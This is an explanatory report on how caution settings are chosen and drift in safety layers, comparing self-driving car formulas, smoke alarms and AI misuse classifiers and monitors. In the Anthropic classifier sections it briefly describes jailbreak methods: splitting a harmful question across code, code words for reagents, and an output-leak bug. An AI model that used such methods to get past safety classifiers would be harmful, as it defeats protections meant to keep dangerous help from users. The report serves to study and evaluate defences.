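# Who sets the caution parameters in AI safety systems, and how they drift

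## What a safety envelope is and which of its settings express caution

A safety envelope is the set of behaviours that a separate safety layer lets a system carry out. The layer blocks, alters or reports anything outside the envelope. Self-driving cars have such layers, and so do the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A caution parameter is a setting that makes the envelope stricter or looser without changing the system itself. One example is the minimum gap that a car must keep from the vehicle ahead.

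### One component proposes, another checks

Engineers use this design when the main component is too complex to verify. A neural network may drive a car well nearly all the time, yet nobody can prove that it will never do something dangerous. So engineers put a simpler component between the network and the car's controls, and concentrate on verifying that component. A common version in control engineering is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides into a high-performance controller that may not be fully verifiable, a monitor that detects when a safety limit is about to be breached, and a backup controller that provides a safe response. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a predefined roll and pull-up manoeuvre. The idea is still used for newer systems, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical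 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends verified safety envelopes as a practical complement to design-time checks where complete verification is still not feasible.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) assigns every safety requirement to the monitor, which contains no machine learning. If the learned component makes a mistake, the monitor shuts the vehicle down, which should keep it safe.

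The best-known checker of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye have promoted since 2017. The car's planner proposes an action, such as a lane change. The checker uses speeds, reaction time and braking ability to calculate whether the gaps to other vehicles would stay safe, and rejects the action if they would not. If another driver cuts in and closes a gap, the checker imposes its own response, such as braking until the distance is safe again. Intel's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)* calls this layer a "safety envelope" and stresses that it is independent of the planner.

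A language model's checker sits in much the same place. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. These smaller AI systems stop the response when they detect that a user is asking for a potentially harmful cybersecurity task or that the model is starting to produce harmful output. The request then goes to a less capable model, called a fallback. Anthropic runs such checks on every user request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

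Running a strong classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so the checker may have more than one stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a lightweight detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The lightweight detector can flag exchanges readily because escalation alone does the user no harm. In an earlier version of the system, about a tenth of traffic went to the second stage.

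Given correct measurements and correct assumptions about other drivers, the car's verdict follows from a formula. A classifier has learned its judgement from examples and can misjudge a request even when it has the full text. So the car's designers express caution mostly in what they assume, while the classifier's designers express it mostly in how they treat doubt. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on guardrails that block, rewrite or escalate an AI agent's action before it executes, lists fallible judgement among the features that are hard to fit into the older theory of such monitors, along with the fact that an action's effects may be irreversible.

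### Why no setting is free of error

Any checker that judges uncertain cases makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item it blocks or flags, such as a student's homework question about viruses. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful item it lets through, such as a request for malware disguised as a riddle.

Adjusting a smoke alarm's sensitivity cannot eliminate both false alarms and late warnings. "Cooking is almost a fire," the engineer Amy Mensch says in NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, an account of tests at the US standards institute. An alarm sensitive enough to detect a smouldering sofa early will also go off when someone fries bacon. Making it less sensitive prevents that false alarm but lets the sofa burn for longer before anyone wakes.

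The American manufacturing standard for smoke alarms now includes tests for both missed fires and nuisance alarms. The 2024 edition requires better detection of smouldering and flaming fires. Because of concern that this alone would make alarms too sensitive, it also added the standard's first nuisance test, in which an alarm must stay silent while a laboratory broils two hamburger patties ten feet away. None of the 45 previous-generation alarms that NIST tested in 2016 could have passed the new standard. The new models detect more kinds of fire, but when NIST researchers cooked bacon, toast and grilled cheese under them, they gave nuisance alarms about as often as the old models. That makes them better detectors, because turning up the sensitivity of an old alarm could not have achieved both results.

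Annoyance also affects safety, because people disable alarms that keep going off. In a report that drew on fire data from the early 2000s, CPSC, the US consumer product safety regulator, said that occupants had disabled up to 20% of installed alarms. A disabled alarm produces no false positives but misses every fire. This applies only partly to AI, because users of a hosted model cannot disable its classifier, though they can switch to another company's model with a weaker one.

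How often an alarm is right also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. If 5 requests in 100,000 are harmful, the base rate is 0.005%. A household burns toast many times for every real fire, so most of its smoke alarms will be for toast, even with a good sensor. Misuse of a widely used AI model is similarly rare compared with harmless use.

Designers who worry more about missing a harm than about annoying users can leave a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the setting and the point where they expect harm, such as an extra five metres beyond the distance a car's formula requires. Anthropic uses the term for false positives it has chosen to accept, meaning requests that are probably harmless but that its classifiers block anyway. For instance, it blocks a large fraction of requests in a category it considers low-risk, which includes scanning publicly accessible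 computer systems. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and acknowledged that users would find this frustrating.

### The assumed adversary, the cutoff and monitoring sensitivity

Caution parameters come in three main kinds. One is the assumed adversary, the attacker or badly behaving other party that a safety layer is designed to withstand. On the road, this is usually a driver who brakes hard. In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, a set of Intel slides, Weast compares a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3, which can brake at 12.57 metres per second squared, with a 1996 Honda Civic, which manages 8.19. The Porsche's stopping distance is about 13 metres shorter. A checker that assumes every car ahead brakes like the Porsche will keep long gaps everywhere. If it assumes they all brake like the Civic, the same formula for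 safe distance will sometimes let it follow too closely.

AI developers make the same sort of choice when they decide which people a security standard must protect against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, includes a security standard for its more capable models. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that this standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Such an edit changes what counts as adequate protection without changing a model or a classifier.

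The cutoff is the score above which a classifier treats an item as harmful. If scores run from 0 to 1, a cutoff of 0.5 blocks more than a cutoff of 0.9. For one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the cutoffs so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then measured how many attacks got through. For the first stage of their two-stage system, they instead chose a cutoff that flagged the vast majority of known attack examples. A cutoff can thus be based on an acceptable refusal rate or on a target for detection, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

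Monitoring sensitivity covers how much activity a developer watches and how suspicious that activity must be to raise an alert. Some monitoring happens after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Fable 5 rated the safety of each conversation right after its own reply. The method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is ten times the WildChat figure and would be too high if each flag meant a refusal, but it may be workable when a flag leads only to a review that the user never notices.

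Other monitoring can interrupt work in progress. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that OpenAI runs on every word fragment its most capable models produce during certain training runs and tests. The detectors pass concerns to more powerful automated investigators. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That rule is a choice about caution because it favors pausing research when the teams are unsure. Apart from any false alarms, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it watches.

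### Capability thresholds and scope

Developers' policies also contain two things that look like caution parameters but serve a different purpose. The first is a capability threshold, which determines whether a model needs certain safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability cannot be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the requirement also applies during development, even if no release is planned. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research institute GovAI, describes a similar structure in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which tied each capability level to required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. A capability threshold is like a building code that requires smoke alarms in certain homes without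 specifying how sensitive the alarms should be.

Crossing a threshold can still change other parameters. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an upcoming model. Until then, its new monitoring rules had applied to training and evaluation runs in which a model used tools. OpenAI left the threshold unchanged but extended the rules to all use of Astra with tools.

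Scope is the written definition of what a safety layer is meant to block, not how strictly it blocks it. Anthropic's published scope for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers includes ransomware but excludes cheating in video games, even though both involve tampering with software. According to the same document, Anthropic can adjust the size of the safety margin separately from the scope.

A classifier's scope can change even when nobody edits its wording. One item on Anthropic's list is the discovery of software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. The company ties this item to uplift, meaning what a model lets a person do beyond what other available tools already allow. As rival models improve, fewer vulnerabilities meet the description, so the classifier should cover fewer of them.

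Scope and strictness should be distinguished because a user cannot tell from outside which one has changed. Suppose a model starts to refuse fewer requests. The developer may have raised the cutoff, in which case more harmful requests will probably get through as well. It may instead have built a better detector. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38% to 0.05% between two generations of classifier, while hired attackers found the newer system harder to break. A looser cutoff could not produce both results. Or the developer may have narrowed the scope, so that requests it used to block on purpose are now permitted. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on out-of-scope content, and a miss when it fails to fire on in-scope content, so changing the scope changes both error rates even if the classifier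 treats every request exactly as before.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported a fall of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks. The Next Web covered the same update in an article by Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Both "improving" and "loosens" are defensible, because Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in more detail and retrained it on new data, and the resulting boundary lets more through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback. The 85% figure does not show how much of the fall came from the new rules and how much came from better discrimination.

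### Drift and deliberate change

The biology update was a deliberate change. Anthropic decided on it as a whole, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and checked the retrained classifier before release. The check supports the fairly modest claim that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

Drift is a series of changes to a caution parameter whose total effect nobody decided on or tested. For example, a team might raise a cutoff slightly after a wave of complaints, then raise it five more times within the year. Each time, it compares the new setting with the previous one and finds little difference, but nobody compares the sixth setting with the original. This is drift even if the team made each change deliberately and logged them all. Drift can also run towards more caution, when a team adds a block after each incident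 and never removes one.

It is easy to see who controls a smoke alarm's sensitivity. An expert panel writes the test, a manufacturer builds the sensor to pass it, and the householder can still silence the alarm with the hush button or by removing the battery. It is harder to tell who controls the caution settings in AI systems. Intel notes that the variables in its driving formulas can be tuned by country and situation to win acceptance from societies and regulators, which leaves open who tunes them. Anthropic chose Fable 5's margin itself, but within days of the launch a US government order had led it to train a stricter classifier. Understanding any caution parameter therefore requires finding out who sets it and what changes it afterwards.

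## How a classifier's cutoff is chosen

A classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap. A student's question about how nerve agents work might score 0.7, while a request for a synthesis route, disguised as a riddle, scores 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.65, the system blocks the student and answers the attacker. A cutoff of 0.55 stops the attacker but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.55 and 0.65. Whoever sets the cutoff has to decide how many harmless requests to block in order to stop one attacker.

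### The trade-off curve

Developers run the classifier on a test set of requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. At each of a range of cutoffs, they calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests blocked, and the detection rate, which is the share of harmful requests blocked. Harmful requests that aren't blocked are called misses. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the trade-off between the two.

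The curve runs from the cutoff that blocks nothing to the cutoff that blocks everything. A classifier that scored requests at random would produce a straight diagonal, because it would have to block 10% of harmless requests to catch 10% of harmful ones. A good classifier's curve climbs steeply and then flattens, because it can catch most harmful requests while blocking few harmless ones. Catching the last few, which look most like ordinary questions, requires blocking many more harmless requests.

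Two classifiers' curves can cross, with one catching more attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1% and the other catching more at 5%. A score averaged over the whole curve then doesn't help someone who knows which side of the crossing they will be working on. *Cost Curves* (2006) addresses this problem. Chatbot developers work at the far left of the curve, where false positives are rare, so the classifier with the better average may be the worse choice for them.

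### The cutoff with the lowest expected cost

Choosing a point on the curve requires some view of how bad each error is. Call the cost of a false positive C_fp and the cost of a miss C_miss, and let p be the probability that a particular request is harmful, given its score. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Allowing is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is at least as cheap when

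(1 − p) × C_fp ≤ p × C_miss

and rearranging gives the rule: block when

p ≥ C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss).

If blocking a harmless request is as bad as missing a harmful one, the system should block when the probability of harm reaches 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it should block at 1%, even though some of the requests it blocks will be 99% likely to be harmless. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a more general rule that allows correct decisions to have good or bad consequences too. He observed that a bank can be right to decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

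The size of the payment matters in that example because the bank loses the amount of any fraud it approves. Elkan put the annoyance of a wrongful refusal at $20, the benefit of stopping a fraud at $20, and the bank's earnings on a legitimate payment at 2%. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 23%, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should block a possible request for help with a pathogen at a much lower probability than a possible request for a phishing email, because the potential harm is much greater.

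The rule applies to probabilities, but a classifier's score often isn't a probability. Elkan describes an old, simple type of classifier that usually ranks examples in the right order but tends to give estimates too close to 0 or 1. He recommends experimenting to find the score that corresponds to the desired probability.

Training data can distort the scores further, because developers may train on a much higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic contains. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, and the classifier gives a request a 99% chance of being harmful, which is accurate for that mixture. If only 1 in 100,000 real requests is harmful, Elkan's correction for the changed base rate lowers that chance to about 0.1%. The correction assumes that harmful requests in real traffic are like those in training, only less common, which is a poor assumption when attackers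 are writing new ones.

### A worked example

Take a service that receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier with two candidate cutoffs.

| | Cutoff A | Cutoff B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests missed per day | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | about 0.1% | about 0.9% |

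If each request comes from a different person, B avoids wrongly blocking about 90,000 users a day but misses 4 more harmful requests, or one more miss for every 22,500 users spared. A developer who chooses B is treating one miss as less bad than about 22,500 false blocks, whether or not anyone at the company has said so. The cost rule gives the same ratio, because about 90,000 requests score between the two cutoffs and 4 of them are harmful, so the average probability of harm in that band is about 1 in 22,500.

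That number of false blocks per missed harmful request might be far too high for spam and far too low for a step towards a biological weapon. Setting it is a judgement about values as well as engineering. The choice of cutoff also depends on the base rate. If 10,000 of the daily requests were harmful, B would still spare about 90,000 users but would miss 400 more harmful requests than A, and the break-even point would fall to about 225 false blocks per missed harmful request. This would make A much more attractive even though the classifier itself had not changed.

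### Setting a refusal budget instead

Developers commonly avoid putting a number on the harm of a missed detection, which is uncomfortable to do. Instead, they set a false positive rate that users will tolerate and accept whatever detection rate the classifier can reach within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* defines it as maximising detection while keeping the false positive rate below a preset level, without assuming the base rate is known.

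A false-positive budget is practical because a developer can measure false positives on ordinary traffic within days, while the base rate of attempted weapons research is unknown. Where a flag leads to human review instead of a block, the reviewers' time determines the budget. The drawback is that a budget of 0.1% selects cutoff B whether there are 100 harmful requests a day or 10,000. Each miss still harms the developer, even though the developer doesn't see the harm.

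Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a published example of a cutoff chosen this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes training them on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of restricted and permitted content. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the model's reply as it is generated and can stop it partway. The aim was to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards, especially universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a domain.

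The researchers' first prototype put robustness ahead of usability and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. For the improved version, they tried combinations of cutoffs for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. The system could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on an over-refusal benchmark. On single-turn WildChat queries, the limit was a 5% false positive rate.

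With these cutoffs, the guarded model blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and answering took 23.7% more computation.

A classifier can stay within a limit on wrongful refusals averaged over all traffic while still refusing a few users often. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. If questions like GPQA's made up one request in a thousand, blocking a quarter of them would anger the chemists asking them but add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

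In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To choose a cutoff, they minimised a weighted average of error rates, giving the miss rate a weight of 5 and the false positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50. When comparing finished classifiers, they also counted false positives on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, with a weight of 2. They wanted almost never to flag ordinary users but could accept occasionally flagging a security researcher.

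Those weights count a percentage point of false positives as ten times as bad as a percentage point of misses. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so in the worked example one percentage point of misses is a single request, while one percentage point of false positives is about 100,000. The weights therefore treat one miss as about as bad as 10,000 false blocks, though they seem to favor users' convenience over stopping attacks. By that standard the developer should choose B.

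### Three ways to block fewer requests

A service may block fewer requests on the same traffic because its cutoff is looser, its classifier is better or its scope is narrower. A looser cutoff only moves the system along its curve, for example from A to B.

A better classifier has a better trade-off curve, and the developer can take the gain as fewer false positives, fewer misses or some of both. Sharma and colleagues improved robustness to attacks by over 40% by training on examples of harmless content. Harmless examples help because a classifier that confuses kitchen chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high cutoff to keep false positives within the limit, and a high cutoff lets more attacks through. Larger classifiers also tended to produce fewer false positives on hard chemistry questions at the same level of robustness.

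The scope of the constitution may also make a large difference. The improved training method gave a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic with a constitution that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 0.38-point rise came from a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Some details of the training also differed, so scope may not explain the whole gap.

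Distinguishing a better classifier from a looser cutoff requires both error rates for the old and new systems, measured on the same test set with the same labels. If false positives and misses have both fallen, the classifier is better. If false positives have fallen and misses have risen, the most likely explanation is a looser cutoff, but a better classifier with a much looser cutoff would give the same pattern. Comparing misses with both systems adjusted to the same false positive rate shows whether the classifier itself has improved.

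To detect a change of scope, evaluators need to label the test set twice, once under the old rules and once under the new ones. For example, a test set might include 200 requests about scanning public websites for weaknesses, which the old rules restricted and the new rules allow. If the old system blocks 180 of them and the new one blocks 20, the new system has 160 more misses under the old labels, or 160 fewer false positives under the new labels. Both descriptions are accurate, but a developer who publishes only one leaves out the most important change, which is the change in the rules.

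The test set must stay the same because error rates depend heavily on its contents. At the same cutoff, one experimental probe that Kramár and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about 1% of short coding prompts and 82% of extremely long ones. Miss rates also vary. The team's preferred probe and a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, each missed 8.58% of short, direct attacks, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have judged the two equally good at catching harm. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

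### Anthropic's second generation of classifiers

The 2026 successor to Anthropic's classifiers shows how hard this comparison is in practice. Cunningham and colleagues began with two kinds of attack that had beaten the earlier design. In one, attackers scattered pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. In the other, they had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the reply looked innocent on its own. To counter these attacks, the new design uses an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the request.

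This increased the safeguards' compute use by half, and the team then reduced it with the two-stage design. In the final version, the first stage passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the two stages' scores. According to Anthropic, this version adds roughly 1% to compute use.

To measure robustness, Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack each system (red-teaming). They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

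| System | Refusals of real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost of safeguards (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Final version | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

Refusals and vulnerabilities both roughly halved from the earlier design to the exchange classifier, which suggests a better tradeoff curve between them. The change from the two-stage version to the final one is harder to interpret, because vulnerabilities fell but refusals rose, and a stricter cutoff alone could have caused both. The final version's clear improvement over the two-stage one is that it uses less compute.

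Anthropic's newer system seems to be better than the original, though by less than the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports. That figure compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points of 2025. The older number is the difference between a guarded and an unguarded model in 5,000 conversations, or about 19 refusals, and Anthropic noted in its post on the original classifiers that it was not statistically significant. It also came from a classifier for chemical weapons alone. In the table's like-for-like comparison, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third.

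Even the like-for-like comparison did not use the same test set. Between campaigns, the team replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards, and the systems guarded different Claude models. The final version's rate also rests on only one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, above the rate measured for the earlier design.

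### What a clean test proves

Even if testing had found no vulnerability, it would only have put an upper limit on the miss rate. If a classifier's true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives roughly 3/n, so after a clean test, one can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3/n. This rule works for n above 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when colleagues reported operations with no complications.

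A classifier that blocks all 300 harmful requests in a test may still miss up to 1% of them in use. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a thousand would take 3,000 harmful requests without a miss. Small tests are close to useless for choosing between cutoffs, because a classifier with cutoff B's 5% miss rate would block all 20 harmful requests in a test more than a third of the time.

Developers can use a test to forecast failures as well as count them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad response, even when it usually didn't. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could make forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that such forecasts can go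 wrong when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test lacked.

Attackers search for inputs that the classifier misses. Their attempts are not independent trials, because attackers learn from each refusal and can share what works. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, everyone who copies it will succeed nearly every time, however many earlier attempts failed.

In Anthropic's first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the 2025 prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result applies to a cutoff that Anthropic could hardly have shipped. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved version only with automated attacks. The participants in the first test also found a bug outside the classifiers that let them receive up to 128 more word fragments of a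 reply after the system had flagged it.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model guarded by classifiers. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The attackers had some advantages. An automated grader told them how they were doing, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, and it added cash prizes on the third day. Still, if Anthropic had planned a five-day test, it could have reported that nobody got through all eight questions.

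The two-stage version of the newer classifiers had a similar history. In about 569,000 attempts, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

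## What a self-driving car assumes about other road users

A self-driving car's caution depends largely on a few assumed numbers, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. With Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formulas, anyone can change those numbers and calculate how the required gap between two cars changes.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued for formulas on statistical grounds. They aimed for one death per billion hours of driving, which they estimated was a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Showing by test driving alone that a car meets that target would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

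Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) was designed as a rule that engineers could prove a car obeys. It is based on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care not to harm others. No driver can prepare for everything. A car in the middle lane of a full motorway cannot save itself if the cars on both sides swerve into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would keep the car off the road. Human drivers make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, and RSS expresses such assumptions as numbers.

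### The safe following distance

The best-known RSS formula covers one car following another in the same lane. In the worst case, the leader suddenly brakes as hard as the designers think a leader might. The follower speeds up during its reaction time, then brakes only as hard as the designers can guarantee. The gap is safe if the follower still stops behind the leader.

Let v be the follower's speed, w the leader's speed, ρ the reaction time, a the follower's possible acceleration, b its guaranteed braking and B the leader's hardest braking. While reacting, the follower covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. A car braking steadily at rate b from speed s travels s²/(2b) before it stops, so the follower needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b). The leader travels w²/(2B). The safe gap is the follower's total distance minus the leader's:

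d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to react, might accelerate at 3.5 m/s² during that time, and can then guarantee braking of 4 m/s². It covers about 15 m while reacting and another 126 m while braking. A leader that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 56 m, so the follower needs a gap of about 85 m. The table changes only the two braking rates.

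| Follower's guaranteed braking | Leader's hardest braking | Safe gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 85 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 96 m |
| 4 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 51 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 141 m |

The safe gap depends heavily on how hard the developer assumes the following car can brake. Raising that figure from 4 m/s² to 6 can halve the gap without changing any assumption about other drivers.

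The same proof covers every row. A car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car brakes as the formula prescribes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the formula ensures that it hits nothing in the meantime. Repeating the argument for each such episode shows that the car never runs into the one ahead, provided the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems. But the proof works just as well if the car ahead is assumed never to brake harder than 5 m/s², although ordinary cars can, so the caution comes entirely from the assumptions.

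Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that assuming the car ahead can brake very hard leaves fewer real events outside the model, but also makes the following car drive very defensively. With no limit on the assumed braking, the follower has to treat every moving car as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible. They argued that regulators should set the values, since these define what each driver may assume about the others.

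The proof's only condition on the numbers is that the leader can brake harder than the follower. The gap is then smallest when both cars have stopped, so checking their final positions is enough. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) showed that the original formula can otherwise give too small a gap. If the follower can brake at 8 m/s² and the leader only at 6 m/s², it gives a gap of 3.4 m in the example above. The calculated final positions put the follower behind the leader, but the cars would collide before stopping. The corrected formula gives 6.8 m.

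### How Intel chose its default values

Intel publishes an open-source software library that implements RSS with default parameter values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* describes these values as suggestions, "open for discussion/regulation", which users can change without rewriting the code. The default reaction time is 1 second for the car itself and 2 seconds for everyone else, because the car can't tell which other vehicles have human drivers. The default for guaranteed braking is 4 m/s², and the default for maximum braking is 8 m/s².

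The two braking figures match a rule of thumb from German driving schools. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s² and doubts that anyone could or should limit them to less. It still chose a default maximum of 8 m/s², because a wide gap between the two figures would make the car too defensive for dense traffic.

Other defaults are much more cautious. At 50 km/h they produce a gap of about 41 m, whereas German drivers commonly leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, or 25 m. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that the self-driving car might be accelerating when the car ahead brakes. Without it, the gap would be about 26 m. Intel considered dropping the assumption when no acceleration is planned, but a car can still gain speed on a slope. And if the formulas became law, a car would have to keep the full gap even when no acceleration was planned.

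The values for sideways movement show most clearly how the need for a usable system influenced the assumptions. Intel pictured a car 2 m wide in the middle of a lane 3 m wide, with half a metre to spare on each side. If the checker assumed that a neighbouring car might drift further than that before correcting itself, it would treat every car in the next lane as a danger. Intel therefore chose values that keep the drift within half a metre. They allow a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² for 2 seconds, which covers 0.4 m, followed by a correction at 0.8 m/s², which takes up the remaining 0.1 m. Cars can swerve much harder than this. Intel based the default on how other drivers have to behave for two cars to pass each other, rather than on measurements of actual driving.

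All of these calculations assume that the car knows where the other vehicles are. But sensors sometimes report a car that isn't there or miss one that is, so designers also have to balance false alarms against misses. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, explain that a false alarm in an automatic emergency brake is dangerous because a car that stops hard for no reason may get hit from behind. Manufacturers therefore tune these brakes to give extremely few false alarms, which makes them miss more real cars. Mobileye's proposed alternative would brake earlier and more gently. A false alarm would then do less harm, so designers could accept more of them and miss fewer real cars.

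### What worst-case assumptions cost

Koopman and colleagues examined what happens when designers try to account for everything that can happen on a road. Intel funded the work and employed Weast, a co-author, so the paper is not a competitor's attack on RSS.

A leader might stop faster than expected, or a follower more slowly, for many reasons. The leader's owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. The follower's brakes may be hot, worn or wet from a puddle. The two cars may also be on different surfaces. In snow, the leader can brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. By one calculation, if both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a follower on ice behind a leader on a good surface needs a gap of more than half a kilometre.

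A car that kept such a gap on a dry summer motorway would be nearly useless. Other drivers would keep moving into the space, and each time the checker would brake to open it again. Designers can avoid this by picking a less extreme worst case, but Koopman and colleagues object to bounds that hold only most of the time, because the risk that a bound fails is then hidden in the proof's assumptions.

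Sometimes no following distance is enough to prevent a collision. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a road that descends into a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The leading car slides down, part of the way up the far side, and then backwards. The following car starts its descent on dry road, reaches the ice halfway down and can't stop either. The two cars collide at the bottom, however far apart they were at the start. A boulder landing on the leading car would also stop it faster than any brakes could. A road can also lose its grip without warning, and Koopman and colleagues cite a lorry that overturned and covered a highway in slime eels.

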